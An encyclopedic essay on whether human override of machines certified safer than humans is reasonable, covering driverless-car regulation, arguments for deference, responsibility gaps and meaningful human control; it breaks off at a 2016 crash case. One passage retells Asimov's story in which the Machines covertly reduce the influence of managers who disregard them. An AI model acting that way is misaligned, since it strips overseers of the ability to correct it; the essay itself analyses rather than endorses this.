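# Human control over machines certified as safer than humans

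## What is certified, and what counts as human control

Human control over certified machines is a problem in the ethics and regulation of automation. It arises when an authorised body has tested a machine, found that it does some task more safely than people do, and approved it for use. People may still want the power to overrule the machine, and they disagree about whether they can reasonably keep it. Versions of the problem arise with weapons, surgical robots and software that recommends medical treatment. Driverless cars are the easiest place to begin, because regulators have set out in some detail what they expect of them.

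Suppose a transport authority has tested a self-driving car, concluded that it crashes less often than human drivers on the roads of one city, and approved it for those roads. Should the car keep its steering wheel, which a passenger can grab if they dislike what the car is doing?

Regulators already face a similar case. *US to Explore Allowing Driverless Cars Without Steering Wheels* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road-safety regulator, said it would "absolutely" consider no longer requiring steering wheels in driverless cars. Three weeks later the agency cleared Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, to charge for rides in cars without steering wheels, once state and local authorities agree. *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (ABC News, 2026) reports a limit of 2,500 vehicles over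 two years, while the company works to prove that the technology is safe. So Zoox is not quite the imagined case, because the agency approved its cars without a wheel before that proof was complete.

### What a certificate covers

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a determination by an independent body that a system complies with the regulations, and describes it as a legal assessment rather than a scientific one. A certificate that compares a machine with people has to specify the task, the conditions, the measure of harm, the humans who serve as the benchmark, and the body that decides.

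The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, defines the driving task as steering, braking, watching the road, signalling and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

The area, type of road, time of day and weather are the conditions that make up the operating domain. Under the European rules, the manufacturer sets these boundaries, and the car must recognise when it reaches them and bring itself to a safe stop. Britain also ties approval to place and circumstance. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car can pass the test for one set of roads and fail it for another.

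How much safer driverless cars appear depends on which harm is counted. The British government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) cites research by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study of insurance claims, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. For approval, the government proposes instead to test whether a car behaves like a careful and competent driver (anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules, adapting to the road), on the assumption that it will then be as safe as one.

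Certification also depends on which humans the machine is compared with. The Law Commissions, the public bodies that review the law in Britain, considered three benchmarks: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The UK Parliament chose safety equal to or higher than that of "careful and competent human drivers", and added that road safety as a whole must improve. *Automated vehicles* points out that the careful and competent standard is stricter than the average, since average drivers include the distracted and the drunk.

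A United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted a similar benchmark in June 2026 (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The binding version is not yet in force. Under the United Nations (2026) notification of 30 July, states have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. The proposed accompanying guidance, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply the benchmark and treats no method as better than the others, so two cars could meet the same standard by quite different measurements.

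All of these rules require "at least as safe", which is weaker than "safer". A careful and competent driver is safer than the average driver, so a certificate on the British model supports the claim that the car is safer than human drivers in general. The European definition of unreasonable risk is looser, because a car would pass if it were no more dangerous than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

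A certificate differs from a manufacturer's own claim because a separate body decides whether to grant it. In the European Union, the manufacturer declares its system free of unreasonable risk, and a public authority then assesses the evidence. The UN rules are similar. The manufacturer submits a "safety case", a documented argument with supporting evidence, and an authority reviews it, as the law blog Inside Global Tech explains in *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

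The American use of "certified" can mislead. In reply to a letter of November 1971, NHTSA told a maker of tow-truck bodies that it does not "approve" vehicles and that certification is the manufacturer's responsibility. NHTSA restated this duty in a 2020 notice. As of May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech, the United States had no federal safety rule for automated driving in force. An American manufacturer can therefore truthfully call its car certified even if nobody outside the company has compared it with human drivers. Waymo's figures are also a manufacturer's claim. They may well be right, but publishing them gives nobody the power to refuse the car. For this dispute, a machine counts as certified only if a body with that power has tested and approved it.

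### Efficient, superior, infallible

"Better than a human driver" can express at least three claims, and people slide between them easily.

The efficiency claim is that the machine does the task faster or more cheaply. A machine can be more efficient than the people it replaces and still be less safe. For example, a delivery firm's driverless vans might run all night without wages and carry twice as many parcels, but hit more parked cars per mile than the firm's drivers did.

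The superiority claim is that the machine errs less often than people, on average, within its operating domain. This is the claim a certificate can support, and it still allows many errors. If human drivers would have had 100 serious-injury crashes over some distance, a machine with Waymo's 85% reduction would still have 15. We can't tell from the average whether a person would have avoided any of those 15.

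The infallibility claim is that the machine does not err, or errs so rarely that its errors can be ignored. No regulator mentioned here makes this claim for cars, and the British government calls it "unrealistic" to expect zero collisions. A pocket calculator comes close to infallibility within the range of numbers it can display. Because people make mistakes, an infallible machine would also be superior, but it need not be efficient. For example, a shuttle that halts whenever anything moves within fifty metres might never hurt anyone, but it might also never reach its destination.

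### Kinds of control

Engineers classify human control by the person's position relative to the "loop", the machine's cycle of sensing and acting. A human in the loop approves each decision before the machine carries it out. A human on the loop watches the machine act and can intervene. A human in command decides only whether, where and how to use the machine.

Writers use the terms for human control differently. Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen, in the Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), trace "in the loop" to an engineering requirement for a person who could halt the system. Their example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that warnings of a nuclear attack were a malfunction. In that older usage, anyone with a stop button is in the loop. Writers on autonomous weapons use other terms. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework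 for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, lists "denied" autonomy, where a person controls every critical event, "supervised" autonomy, where people monitor throughout and intervene when required, and "boxed" autonomy, where a person confines the system to set limits. These correspond closely, though not exactly, to in the loop, on the loop and in command.

A person can hold any of these positions without having real influence. The usual term for control with real influence is "meaningful human control". It requires that the machine's behavior respond to human reasons (tracking) and that some person can fairly be held responsible for that behavior (tracing).

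An override is a human act that stops, changes or replaces what the machine would have done in a particular case. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the engineer John McDermid says people can override a system only if they have the time, knowledge and skill. He separates this from control before operation, when people decide whether to deploy the system. Where nobody could intervene fast enough, he says, people exercise control through that earlier decision.

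The power to withdraw a machine differs from the power to override it. A passenger who grabs the wheel acts on one car, within seconds, based on what they can see through the windscreen. The British transport minister can suspend or withdraw the approval of every car of a type, for instance because one has broken a traffic rule or because the type no longer passes the test. The UK Parliament also let the minister suspend an approval on suspicion while an inquiry runs. The minister keeps these powers even when the cars have no steering wheel. Regulators can also limit the number of vehicles. Europe's scheme for driverless vehicles capped each type at 1,500 registrations a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) began to lift that cap, starting with cars that park themselves.

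Overrides also differ in how much control they give people. The European Commission requires every fully automated vehicle to give its occupants a means of requesting a stop. The passenger decides that the car will stop, and the automated system selects a safe way to do it. Some approved vehicles also have a driver's seat, but they may switch between automated and manual driving only at a standstill, so a passenger cannot take control while the car is moving. The Commission requires more human control over self-parking cars. Tests must show that a person inside can use the controls to override or deactivate the system while the car is moving, and that a person outside can do so too.

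British law also provides for handovers that the car initiates, unlike an override, which the person initiates. A car travels "autonomously" under the Act only if nobody is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention, so the definition excludes a human on the loop. Some approved cars will still carry a "user-in-charge", who must take the controls when the car issues a "transition demand". The warning must be long enough for the person to prepare, and the car must cope safely if the person fails to respond.

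### Two meanings of autonomy

The two sides of the dispute use the word "autonomy" with different meanings. In *Autonomy*, the philosopher Michael Wheeler starts from a common root, the capacity for self-governance, which he finds both in a region's wish for independence and in a patient's right to make informed and uncoerced decisions about treatment. Applied to today's machines, the word has a weaker sense, that people have ceded a significant degree of control to the system within some domain.

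Machine autonomy describes how a device operates. Fisher and colleagues call a system autonomous if it can make decisions and act on them without human supervision, and they distinguish the level of autonomy from its scope. A vacuum cleaner that finds its own way around the furniture has some autonomy, and the scope is greater if it also plans when to clean. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and standing to direct their own life by their own reasons. Having that standing means that other people owe the person some respect for their choices, which they do not owe a vacuum cleaner that sets its own schedule.

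Personal autonomy and machine autonomy can vary independently. A blind person may gain personal autonomy from a highly autonomous car, since they still pick the destination. A courier who drives an ordinary van along a route that an employer dictates minute by minute has little personal autonomy at work, and the van has no machine autonomy. A self-driving car therefore doesn't necessarily diminish its passenger's autonomy, though the shared word can suggest that the passenger must lose whatever autonomy the car gains.

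### Reductio ad absurdum

In logic, a reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by assuming it and deriving something absurd. For example, if there were a largest whole number N, then N + 1 would be a larger whole number, which is a contradiction. Therefore, there is no largest whole number.

In a mathematical reductio ad absurdum, the absurdity is a contradiction, which disproves the claim. In ethics and politics, it is usually a consequence that the arguer expects no sensible person to accept, so the proof is less secure. A defender of the claim can deny that the consequence follows, or accept it and deny that it is absurd. In the dispute over certified machines, the claim tested this way is that keeping human control is reasonable.

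## The argument that controlling a safer machine is unreasonable

According to the argument for deference, it is unreasonable for people to keep control of a machine once an authority has certified it as safer than people. The best-known version is about cars, and others are about medical diagnosis and public health. Their proponents don't all want the same thing.

### Human drivers as "drunk robots"

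Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, expect that driverless cars will eventually save lives, as engineers promise, but think the consequences are more radical than the engineers admit. They argue that it is unethical to sell driverless cars as long as they are no safer than human drivers, and that it should be illegal for people to drive once the cars pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do.

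Their reasoning depends on who bears the risk. People arguably have a right to risk their own lives, but a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't agreed to it. Sparrow and Howard can't quite say that people have no right to endanger others, because the law allows driving even though every driver does so. Governments could also save lives by enforcing lower speed limits, but choose not to.

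Sparrow and Howard argue that the public resents risks that nobody needs to run to get the benefits of driving. They cite the strong support for drink-driving laws and the growing support for laws on passive smoking. People have put up with the risk from sober drivers until now because somebody had to drive. Once a safer machine can do the driving, a person who takes the wheel becomes what Sparrow and Howard call "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", because they add a risk as unnecessary as the one a drunk driver adds today.

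Speed limiters are a problem for this reasoning because they too would greatly reduce deaths, yet the public has never demanded them. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, while a driverless car frees them from a chore, so people will have less sympathy for anyone who refuses a driverless car. That is a prediction about public opinion, and it doesn't show that refusing a limiter is more defensible than refusing a driverless car.

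Sparrow and Howard think it would be dangerous to compromise by letting the car drive while a person in the seat supervises. Someone watching a car that is 99.9% reliable soon stops paying attention, and then needs at least two seconds, and possibly more than thirty, to grasp what is happening on the road.

They don't expect governments to outlaw all manual driving overnight, since people keep their cars for about ten years and some people are attached to theirs. They find two milder laws more plausible. One would require every new car to drive itself and offer no manual option. The other would forbid manual driving on public roads in any car that can drive itself.

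Sparrow and Howard say little about why the comparison with drunkenness holds. Bhargava and Berkey try to supply the missing argument in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. They propose that a person must not pursue an end in a way that puts others at significantly higher risk of death and injury than another way that is equally available, about as effective and about as costly. They apply this principle to an assumed future in which driverless cars are as easy to get as ordinary ones, cost about the same, serve travellers' purposes equally well, and impose less risk on other people. Driving would then be the riskier way to travel, so the principle would forbid it.

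They defend the principle by asking why drunk driving is wrong. Their answer is that it puts others at more risk than driving sober, and that the driver can avoid adding this risk with little trouble. People must avoid it even when that is somewhat inconvenient, because they have to find a sober driver or wait. So the best explanation of why drunk driving is wrong is a slightly stronger principle, which forbids the riskier way of doing something even if the safer way is modestly more burdensome. Anyone who accepts this stronger principle must also accept the original one.

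Bhargava and Berkey would count even a 5 or 10% greater risk as significant when drivers impose it on a large population, so the machine doesn't have to be as much safer than a sober driver as a sober driver is than a drunk one. They treat giving up the pleasure of driving as a modest sacrifice. Nobody would excuse drunk driving on the ground that staying sober is less fun, and people who love driving can still do it on a private track.

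### When human and robot experts disagree

In medicine, the argument starts from the way doctors justify their decisions. In *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, Millar and Kerr ask when people should hand decisions to "expert robots". They call a robot an expert if strong evidence shows that it consistently gets better average results on a well-defined task than the average human expert. This is a form of the superiority claim. Their main example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat the two leading champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM later adapted it to help doctors choose cancer drugs.

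Under evidence-based practice, the accepted standard in medicine, doctors should do what the best available evidence supports. A pharmacist who knows that acetaminophen works best for a high fever ought to recommend it. Millar and Kerr call this the "normative pull" of evidence and think it also applies to choosing who decides. If the evidence shows that a robot diagnoses better than doctors, it also supports letting the robot make the diagnosis. The robot's output then has authority over the decision, instead of being one more thing for the doctor to consider.

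They test this on urgent cases in which a doctor and a robot have no time to compare reasons. If both recommend the right treatment, or both recommend the wrong one, it makes little difference who has the final say.

A doctor who follows the robot can justify the decision to the patient by pointing to the robot's better record, but a doctor who wrongly overrules it and harms the patient cannot.

Suppose instead that the doctor is right and the robot is wrong, so the override saves the patient. Millar and Kerr argue that this is not a good reason to keep the override, because nobody could have told this case from the previous one at the time. In both cases, two experts disagreed, each had reasons, and the only systematic difference between the experts was the robot's better record. Millar and Kerr attribute the doctor's success to moral luck, the philosophers' term for cases where our moral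 judgement of an act depends on things outside the person's control. They also reject a rule that lets doctors override the robot when the contrary evidence is "clear", because experts who disagree tend to think the evidence is clearly on their own side.

Millar and Kerr do accept that a doctor may override a machine that has plainly malfunctioned, as Watson did when it placed Toronto in the United States. They see little difficulty where there is time to examine the reasons for both the doctor's decision and the machine's. They also admit that they have given little thought to why keeping human control might be a good thing.

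The chapter's opening quotation comes from "The Evitable Conflict", a short story by Isaac Asimov. In the story, giant computers called the Machines run the world economy, and small faults have begun to appear in its output. Stephen Byerley, the World Coordinator, cannot tell whether the problem is trivial or means the end of humanity. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin concludes that the faults are deliberate. Some managers have been disregarding the Machines' instructions, and the Machines allow for this and quietly reduce their opponents' influence. Calvin thinks it may be wonderful that humanity has lost its say in its own future.

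Millar and Kerr borrow Byerley's uncertainty, without discussing the plot, and apply it to the choice between handing expert decisions to robots and keeping them with humans. They also quote Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who wrote that people might drift into dependence on machines because the machines' decisions bring better results. Millar and Kerr find the basic logic neither distant nor far-fetched, though they don't predict his dystopia.

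Philosophers have a parallel argument about what to believe. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, describes a view he calls AI preemptionism, on which users should replace their own reasons with the verdict of a more reliable system instead of weighing the two together. The argument for it is that if a system's track record shows it is right more often than you are, mixing in your own opinion risks making you less accurate. A doctor who weighs the robot's advice against their own opinion and then overrules it is doing this. Lange rejects preemptionism, partly because a good record can make a system look infallible when it isn't.

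### The public-health case

In late 2025, the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin argued in *The New York Times* that the United States had a public-health duty to expand driverless cars quickly. His central comparison, quoted in Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, is to a drug trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works so well that it would be unethical to keep giving other patients a placebo.

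Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol then organised an open letter, which 18 other clinicians initially signed. In Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America's Road Deaths*, they cite newer Waymo data covering more than 170 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had and 96% fewer crashes at intersections. They write that doctors work to change the standard of care when a treatment shows a benefit this large. Carmody (2026) reports a separate estimate from a study in *JAMA Surgery* that self-driving cars might prevent as many as a million injuries in the United States over ten years.

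Waymo employees wrote the study behind the earlier figure of 85%, as Axios points out, and the newer data also come from the company. The doctors seem aware of this problem, because they ask for standard crash reporting from every operator and independent audits to check the companies' figures against police reports and insurance claims.

They want states to let driverless cars operate where the data support it, but they don't ask for a ban on driving. "We are not asking anyone to surrender their keys," they write, and some say they love to drive. Donnelly (2025), a property developer in Toronto, goes much further in *The public health case for eliminating human drivers*. He takes Waymo's record to suggest that nobody should drive any more.

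Schneier compares Slotkin's essay with a book that uses drug trials to argue the opposite. One of its authors writes that if a drug trial had caused as many deaths as the testing of driverless cars, somebody would have halted it. This is a weak argument, because patients die during trials of cancer drugs, and those deaths count against a drug only if more patients die on it than in the comparison group.

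The medical analogy also supports only limited deference. After regulators approve a drug, they keep watching for side effects and can withdraw it, and a patient can usually refuse to take it.

### The reductio, step by step

None of these authors sets out the whole argument as a reductio. Bhargava and Berkey come closest, but they argue directly from their principle and mainly discuss the choice to drive an ordinary car. The following version is a reconstruction.

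1. Suppose it is reasonable for a person to keep control over a machine certified as safer than humans.
2. That control makes a difference only when the person departs from what the machine would have done.
3. Each departure replaces a safer chooser with a less safe one.
4. So it is reasonable to let a less safe chooser displace a safer one.
5. By the same standard, it is reasonable to let a drunk driver take the wheel from a sober one.
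6. That is absurd.
7. So it is not reasonable to keep control over the machine.

On this argument, the steering wheel in the self-driving car approved for one city is either useless or harmful. If the passengers never touch it, it adds to the price of the car without preventing any crashes. If a passenger does grab it, control passes to a driver with a worse record than the car's.

Some philosophers would treat the argument's conclusion as a reason to reject one of its premises. Bhargava and Berkey observe that most people take it for granted that ordinary driving is permissible. If a theory of risk implied that driving was wrong, these people would treat that as a reason to reject the theory. Someone who reasons this way could accept every comparison between the sober driver and the machine and still conclude that the standard in step 5 must be mistaken. Bhargava and Berkey reply that driving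 seemed beyond question because its risks seemed unavoidable. If so, our confidence that driving is permissible formed before safer machines existed, and it is a poor guide once they do.

### What the argument assumes

The steps work only with five premises that they leave unstated.

One assumption is that the only purpose of control is safety. Without this assumption, step 4 leaves out other possible reasons for control. A hospital might want a doctor in charge so that somebody is accountable for the treatment, or a passenger might want to be able to stop and help a stranger at the roadside. Bhargava and Berkey do allow for other purposes, since their argument applies only where the driverless car serves travellers' ends as well as an ordinary car would. But they treat the lost pleasure of driving as a small drawback.

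North Dakota University System's *A Duty to Use Autonomous Vehicles?* gives freedom more weight. It argues that a duty to use a self-driving car would need extraordinary evidence, because such a duty limits a person's power to decide. The technology would have to significantly lower severe risks that people impose on others without their consent, with no considerably better or fairer alternative and no excessive burden on the user. A sufficiently safe and cheap car might still meet these conditions.

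Step 3 also assumes that a machine that is better on average is better in each case. Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right nine times out of ten and a human who is right seven times out of ten. Suppose they each make the same 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and never make the same mistake. They will disagree 40 times, and the robot will be right in 30 of those cases and the doctor in 10. If the doctor always overruled the robot, the number of correct diagnoses would fall from 90 to 70, but if the doctor overruled it only in those 10 cases, all 100 would be correct.

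Millar and Kerr would say that the doctor can't pick out those 10 cases in advance. This is a good reply if the doctor has only the information the robot has, but it is much weaker if the patient has just mentioned a drug that isn't in the medical record. Lange allows for such cases. He holds that users should normally defer to the system, but should hold back or think again in any of four situations: the question falls outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system's output plausibly doesn't account for.

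Michael Santoro, a professor of management, defends the machine against this kind of objection in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. In his example, intelligence links a threat to a white van, and soldiers who see one must judge whether it is dangerous from its movements, its timing and what is nearby. He argues that engineers can in principle build these cues into a model if they are regular enough to guide soldiers, and that soldiers' overrides are unreliable if they rest on intuition under stress. His argument may hold for some future machine, but a machine certified last year may lack a cue that a person has now, which gives that person some reason to overrule it.

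A defender of the reductio could drop the claim about each case and argue instead that a general power to override does more harm than good. A certificate doesn't establish this, because it compares the machine alone with people alone, while the choice here is between the machine alone and the machine with a person who can step in.

Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, compare driverless cars with and without human intervention, which is the relevant comparison. If driverless cars cut accidents by 15%, and requiring users to intervene would cut deaths by another 15%, users would seem to have a moral obligation to watch for failures. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin suspect that as the cars improve, interventions might cause more accidents than they prevent, but they leave this question to empirical data. If the data confirmed their suspicion, the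 defender would have a good case against the override, based on that data as well as the certificate.

The certificate must also be true and stay true. If the tests missed a dangerous fault, a software update introduces one, or the car leaves its operating domain, the passenger who grabs the wheel may be making the safer choice.

Step 2 assumes that control means overriding the machine case by case. But a minister's power to suspend a whole type of car is also control. That power can matter even when nobody uses it, because a manufacturer that could lose approval for its cars has a reason to fix faults early.

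The remaining premise is that nobody is entitled to choose the riskier option. Whether this is true depends largely on who bears the risk. Sparrow and Howard base their argument on risks to third parties, but a patient who refuses the robot's recommended treatment mainly endangers herself. A doctor who overrules the robot against the patient's wishes endangers someone else, so the comparison with a drunk driver fits the doctor better than the patient.

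Even when others bear the risk, the comparison depends on why drunk driving is wrong. Perhaps the drunk falls below a standard of care that everyone on the road may demand. A careful, sober driver meets that standard, and doesn't start doing wrong when a better machine comes along. Bhargava and Berkey instead think the drunk does wrong by adding an easily avoidable risk, and soon the same will be true of the sober driver. Drunk driving is wrong on both explanations, so the example can't show which is right.

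Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, reject one threshold view, that people accept the risks of traffic because they are too small to matter. They hold that the risks are not negligible and that people accept them only in return for some compensation. The history of car safety also gives the comparative view some support, since governments required seatbelts and airbags once these could prevent deaths. Someone who believes in a fixed standard could reply that the standard itself rose, but they would then have to explain why it should stop rising at the level a careful human can reach when most of the traffic is safer than that.

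### Three conclusions

People can draw three different conclusions from the argument for deference: that the law should ban people from doing the task, that designers should remove the override, or that all human oversight should end. Phrases such as "letting go of the wheel" could mean any of them.

The reductio isn't enough to justify a ban, because someone who drives a twenty-year-old van isn't overruling a machine. To show that this driver is doing wrong, one must add that a driverless vehicle is available to them, would do the job as well and would cost them little more. Bhargava and Berkey add these conditions, and they accept that a government couldn't outlaw driving as soon as driverless cars went on sale, because many people couldn't afford one. They defend a ban on making and selling new ordinary cars for public roads, with a transition period in which people could keep driving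 the cars they have.

Bhargava and Berkey support this ban with an analogy to compulsory vaccination. Each person who switches to a driverless car protects others, and the protection grows as more people switch. They cite an estimate that driverless cars would save 1,100 lives a year in the United States if they made up 10% of vehicles, 9,600 at 50%, and 21,700 at 90%, so each percentage point between 50 and 90 would save nearly three times as many lives as each of the first ten. They think the case for a ban is stronger than that for compulsory vaccination, because nobody has to accept a needle or a new kind of risk. But their argument relies on forecasts for a whole fleet, which a certificate for one machine doesn't provide.

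The reductio applies most directly to removing the override. If all its premises held, a passenger's power to take over a certified car would only add risk. Bhargava and Berkey reach a similar conclusion about cars with both an autonomous and a manual mode. They say it would be wrong to use the manual mode on public roads, and that manufacturers shouldn't offer it merely for pleasure.

Control in emergencies is less settled, even among people who want a ban. Müller and Gogoll mention whether people should always be able to take control through an emergency mode, but set the question aside as irrelevant to their discussion. A country could therefore ban manual driving and still require an emergency override.

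How far step 3 applies also depends on the kind of override. It hardly applies when a passenger only requests a stop, as the European rules allow, because the request changes the plan but leaves the safer driver in control. It applies much more clearly when a passenger takes over the steering at speed.

The reductio doesn't justify ending all oversight. A regulator who withdraws a car because its crash record has worsened is acting on the same kind of evidence that justified approving it, unlike a drunk who pushes a sober driver aside. Santoro rejects last-minute overrides of individual military decisions, but still wants people to set a system's limits in advance and to watch for signs of systematic failure, such as a drift in its pattern of engagements. The argument for deference also depends on this kind of oversight. If nobody examined the machine's record or tested it again after an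 update, people would soon lose their grounds for believing that it made safer choices than a human.

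## Control as a condition of responsibility

People may want control over a machine for reasons other than safety, contrary to what the reductio assumes. Davidovic (2023) complains in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that people who call for human control rarely say why they want it, and she distinguishes five purposes.

One reason to keep humans in control of machines is safety, since a person may catch a machine's mistakes. Another is responsibility, so that somebody answers for the harm a machine does. Some people want control to protect dignity, because they think a human should make the final decision to kill someone. Control can also give people a say in the systems used to judge them, as when a prisoner understands a parole algorithm well enough to challenge its assessment. Finally, the appearance of control alone may help an institution keep the public's trust. Davidovic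 suggests that some driverless cars might keep a human backup who makes no statistical difference to safety but reassures pedestrians, though she leaves open whether that would be a good reason to keep one.

Davidovic thinks that when the purpose of human control is safety, whether a person is in the loop, on the loop or only in command should depend solely on evidence about what works.

If the purpose of human control is to have someone answer for failures, an institution has more freedom in choosing that person. It can look to the people who designed, bought or deployed the machine. Davidovic thinks even an arbitrary assignment of responsibility might be enough, as long as it is clear. That may be true of legal liability, but philosophers who write about responsibility gaps want to know whether anyone could fairly be blamed. If a law made the mayor liable for every driverless-car crash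 in the city, victims would know whom to sue, but it would be unfair to blame her because she would have done nothing wrong.

### The responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, the operating manual passes control from the maker to the user by telling the user what the machine will do. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns the house down with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

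Matthias then argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement. He imagines a Mars rover that chooses its route using its records of what each stretch of ground looked like and how hard it was to cross. It falls into a hole. The operator on Earth gave no command to go there. The programmer chose a suitable algorithm and implemented it correctly, but the rover's choice depended on experience it gathered after landing. In another example, an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the optimum, but it couldn't have predicted this wait. A machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors, so Matthias doesn't regard them as defects that somebody failed to remove.

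He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that they will do some harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible.

A good safety record doesn't establish who is responsible when a machine causes harm. In a footnote, Matthias considers the statistic that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance, and says it doesn't usefully answer the question of responsibility. A safety certificate doesn't answer it either. Suppose the self-driving car approved for one city kills a cyclist, and her family asks who is answerable. The transport authority can truthfully reply that the car kills fewer cyclists than human drivers do, but the family still won't know who is answerable for her death.

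The argument fits some certified machines better than others. Unlike the elevator in the tower, a car whose software changes only through approved updates doesn't learn new behavior on the road. But its engineers may still be unable to predict which scenes will make it fail, because they can find out what a neural network has learned only by testing it.

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who would be to blame if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed soldiers who had laid down their weapons. Its programmers may have warned the military that it could attack the wrong targets. If it learns, blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer ordered the mission but didn't choose the target. Punishing the aircraft would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that moved us, as a person's suffering does. Sparrow compares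 such weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too immature to be held responsible for what they do.

Sparrow adds the moral premise that it is wrong to fight with a weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible for the deaths it causes. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that somebody accepts responsibility for killing them, and that their relatives are entitled to know who did it and why. It follows that armies shouldn't deploy such weapons, even accurate ones.

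The weakest step in Sparrow's argument concerns the commanding officer. Sparrow accepts that using a merely unpredictable weapon is like firing long-range artillery, where the officer knows that some shells will miss and is responsible for the decision to fire. He excuses the officer only when the weapon is "really" choosing its own targets, and he admits that he can't say precisely what that involves. A certified car seems much closer to artillery, since nobody can predict each of its errors but people have estimated how often they occur. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion on different grounds, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to divide responsibility for what such weapons do.

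Other philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* names several of them, including Daniel Tigard, who thinks there is no gap once we clarify the concepts. There are accidents for which we blame nobody. Matthias gives the example of a technician on Earth who steers a rover through a Martian sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. But a driverless car's crash isn't much like that accident, because a company chose to put the car on the road and makes money from it.

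*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on technology for managing emergencies, reports a distinction between responsibility gaps in which nobody can be blamed for a harm, those in which nobody can explain why it happened, and those in which nobody is in a position to prevent it. For a certified machine, the last kind is probably the most serious, because it leads to more crashes.

A defender of deference can accept all of this and still object that human control could lead to more injuries. In the earlier example, a certified machine reduced serious-injury crashes from 100 to 15. If holding somebody responsible required people to drive again, the other 85 crashes could return. Few of the people injured in those crashes would think that having someone to blame was worth being injured. Anyone who wants human control for the sake of responsibility therefore needs a form of control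 that preserves the machine's safety advantage.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) builds on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with agoraphobia may see someone in the street who needs help and know that he ought to go out, but be unable to, so his behaviour doesn't respond to the reason he recognises. The paper applies the theory to a larger system made up of a machine, the people around it and the rules they work under. It argues that such a system is under meaningful human control only if it meets two conditions, tracking and tracing.

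Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if the reasons or the facts had been different. For example, software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs did very well, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow and the software was detecting the snow. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. So a machine can have an excellent record and still fail to track what people care about.

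The definition doesn't specify whose reasons count, and they needn't be the user's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a driverless car to follow the traffic rules set by a public authority, not one driver's peculiar reading of them. Calvert describes a scale that runs from "proximal" reasons, such as a driver's reasons for a particular manoeuvre, to "distal" ones, such as a society's norms. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track proximal reasons perfectly while failing to track distal ones. A car that speeds up whenever its passenger is in a hurry would be an example.

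Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that other people may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver may be too drunk at the moment of a crash to be responsible for what he does then, but we trace his responsibility back to his decision to drink when he knew he would be driving. With a machine, we may have to trace responsibility back to a different person, such as an engineer or an official.

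The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know an autonomous weapon's limits but assume that the commanders will deal with those limits, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. This leaves a responsibility gap even though nobody intends any misuse.

Meaningful human control doesn't guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses a weapon that can't follow the laws of war to carry out an unlawful attack, the weapon is under her control and she is guilty of the attack.

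### A crash in 2016

In 2016, a driver died when his car, in autonomous mode, hit a large white truck that its software had classified as a piece of sky. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention this crash in their introduction but don't analyse it, so what follows is a reconstruction of how their conditions apply to it.

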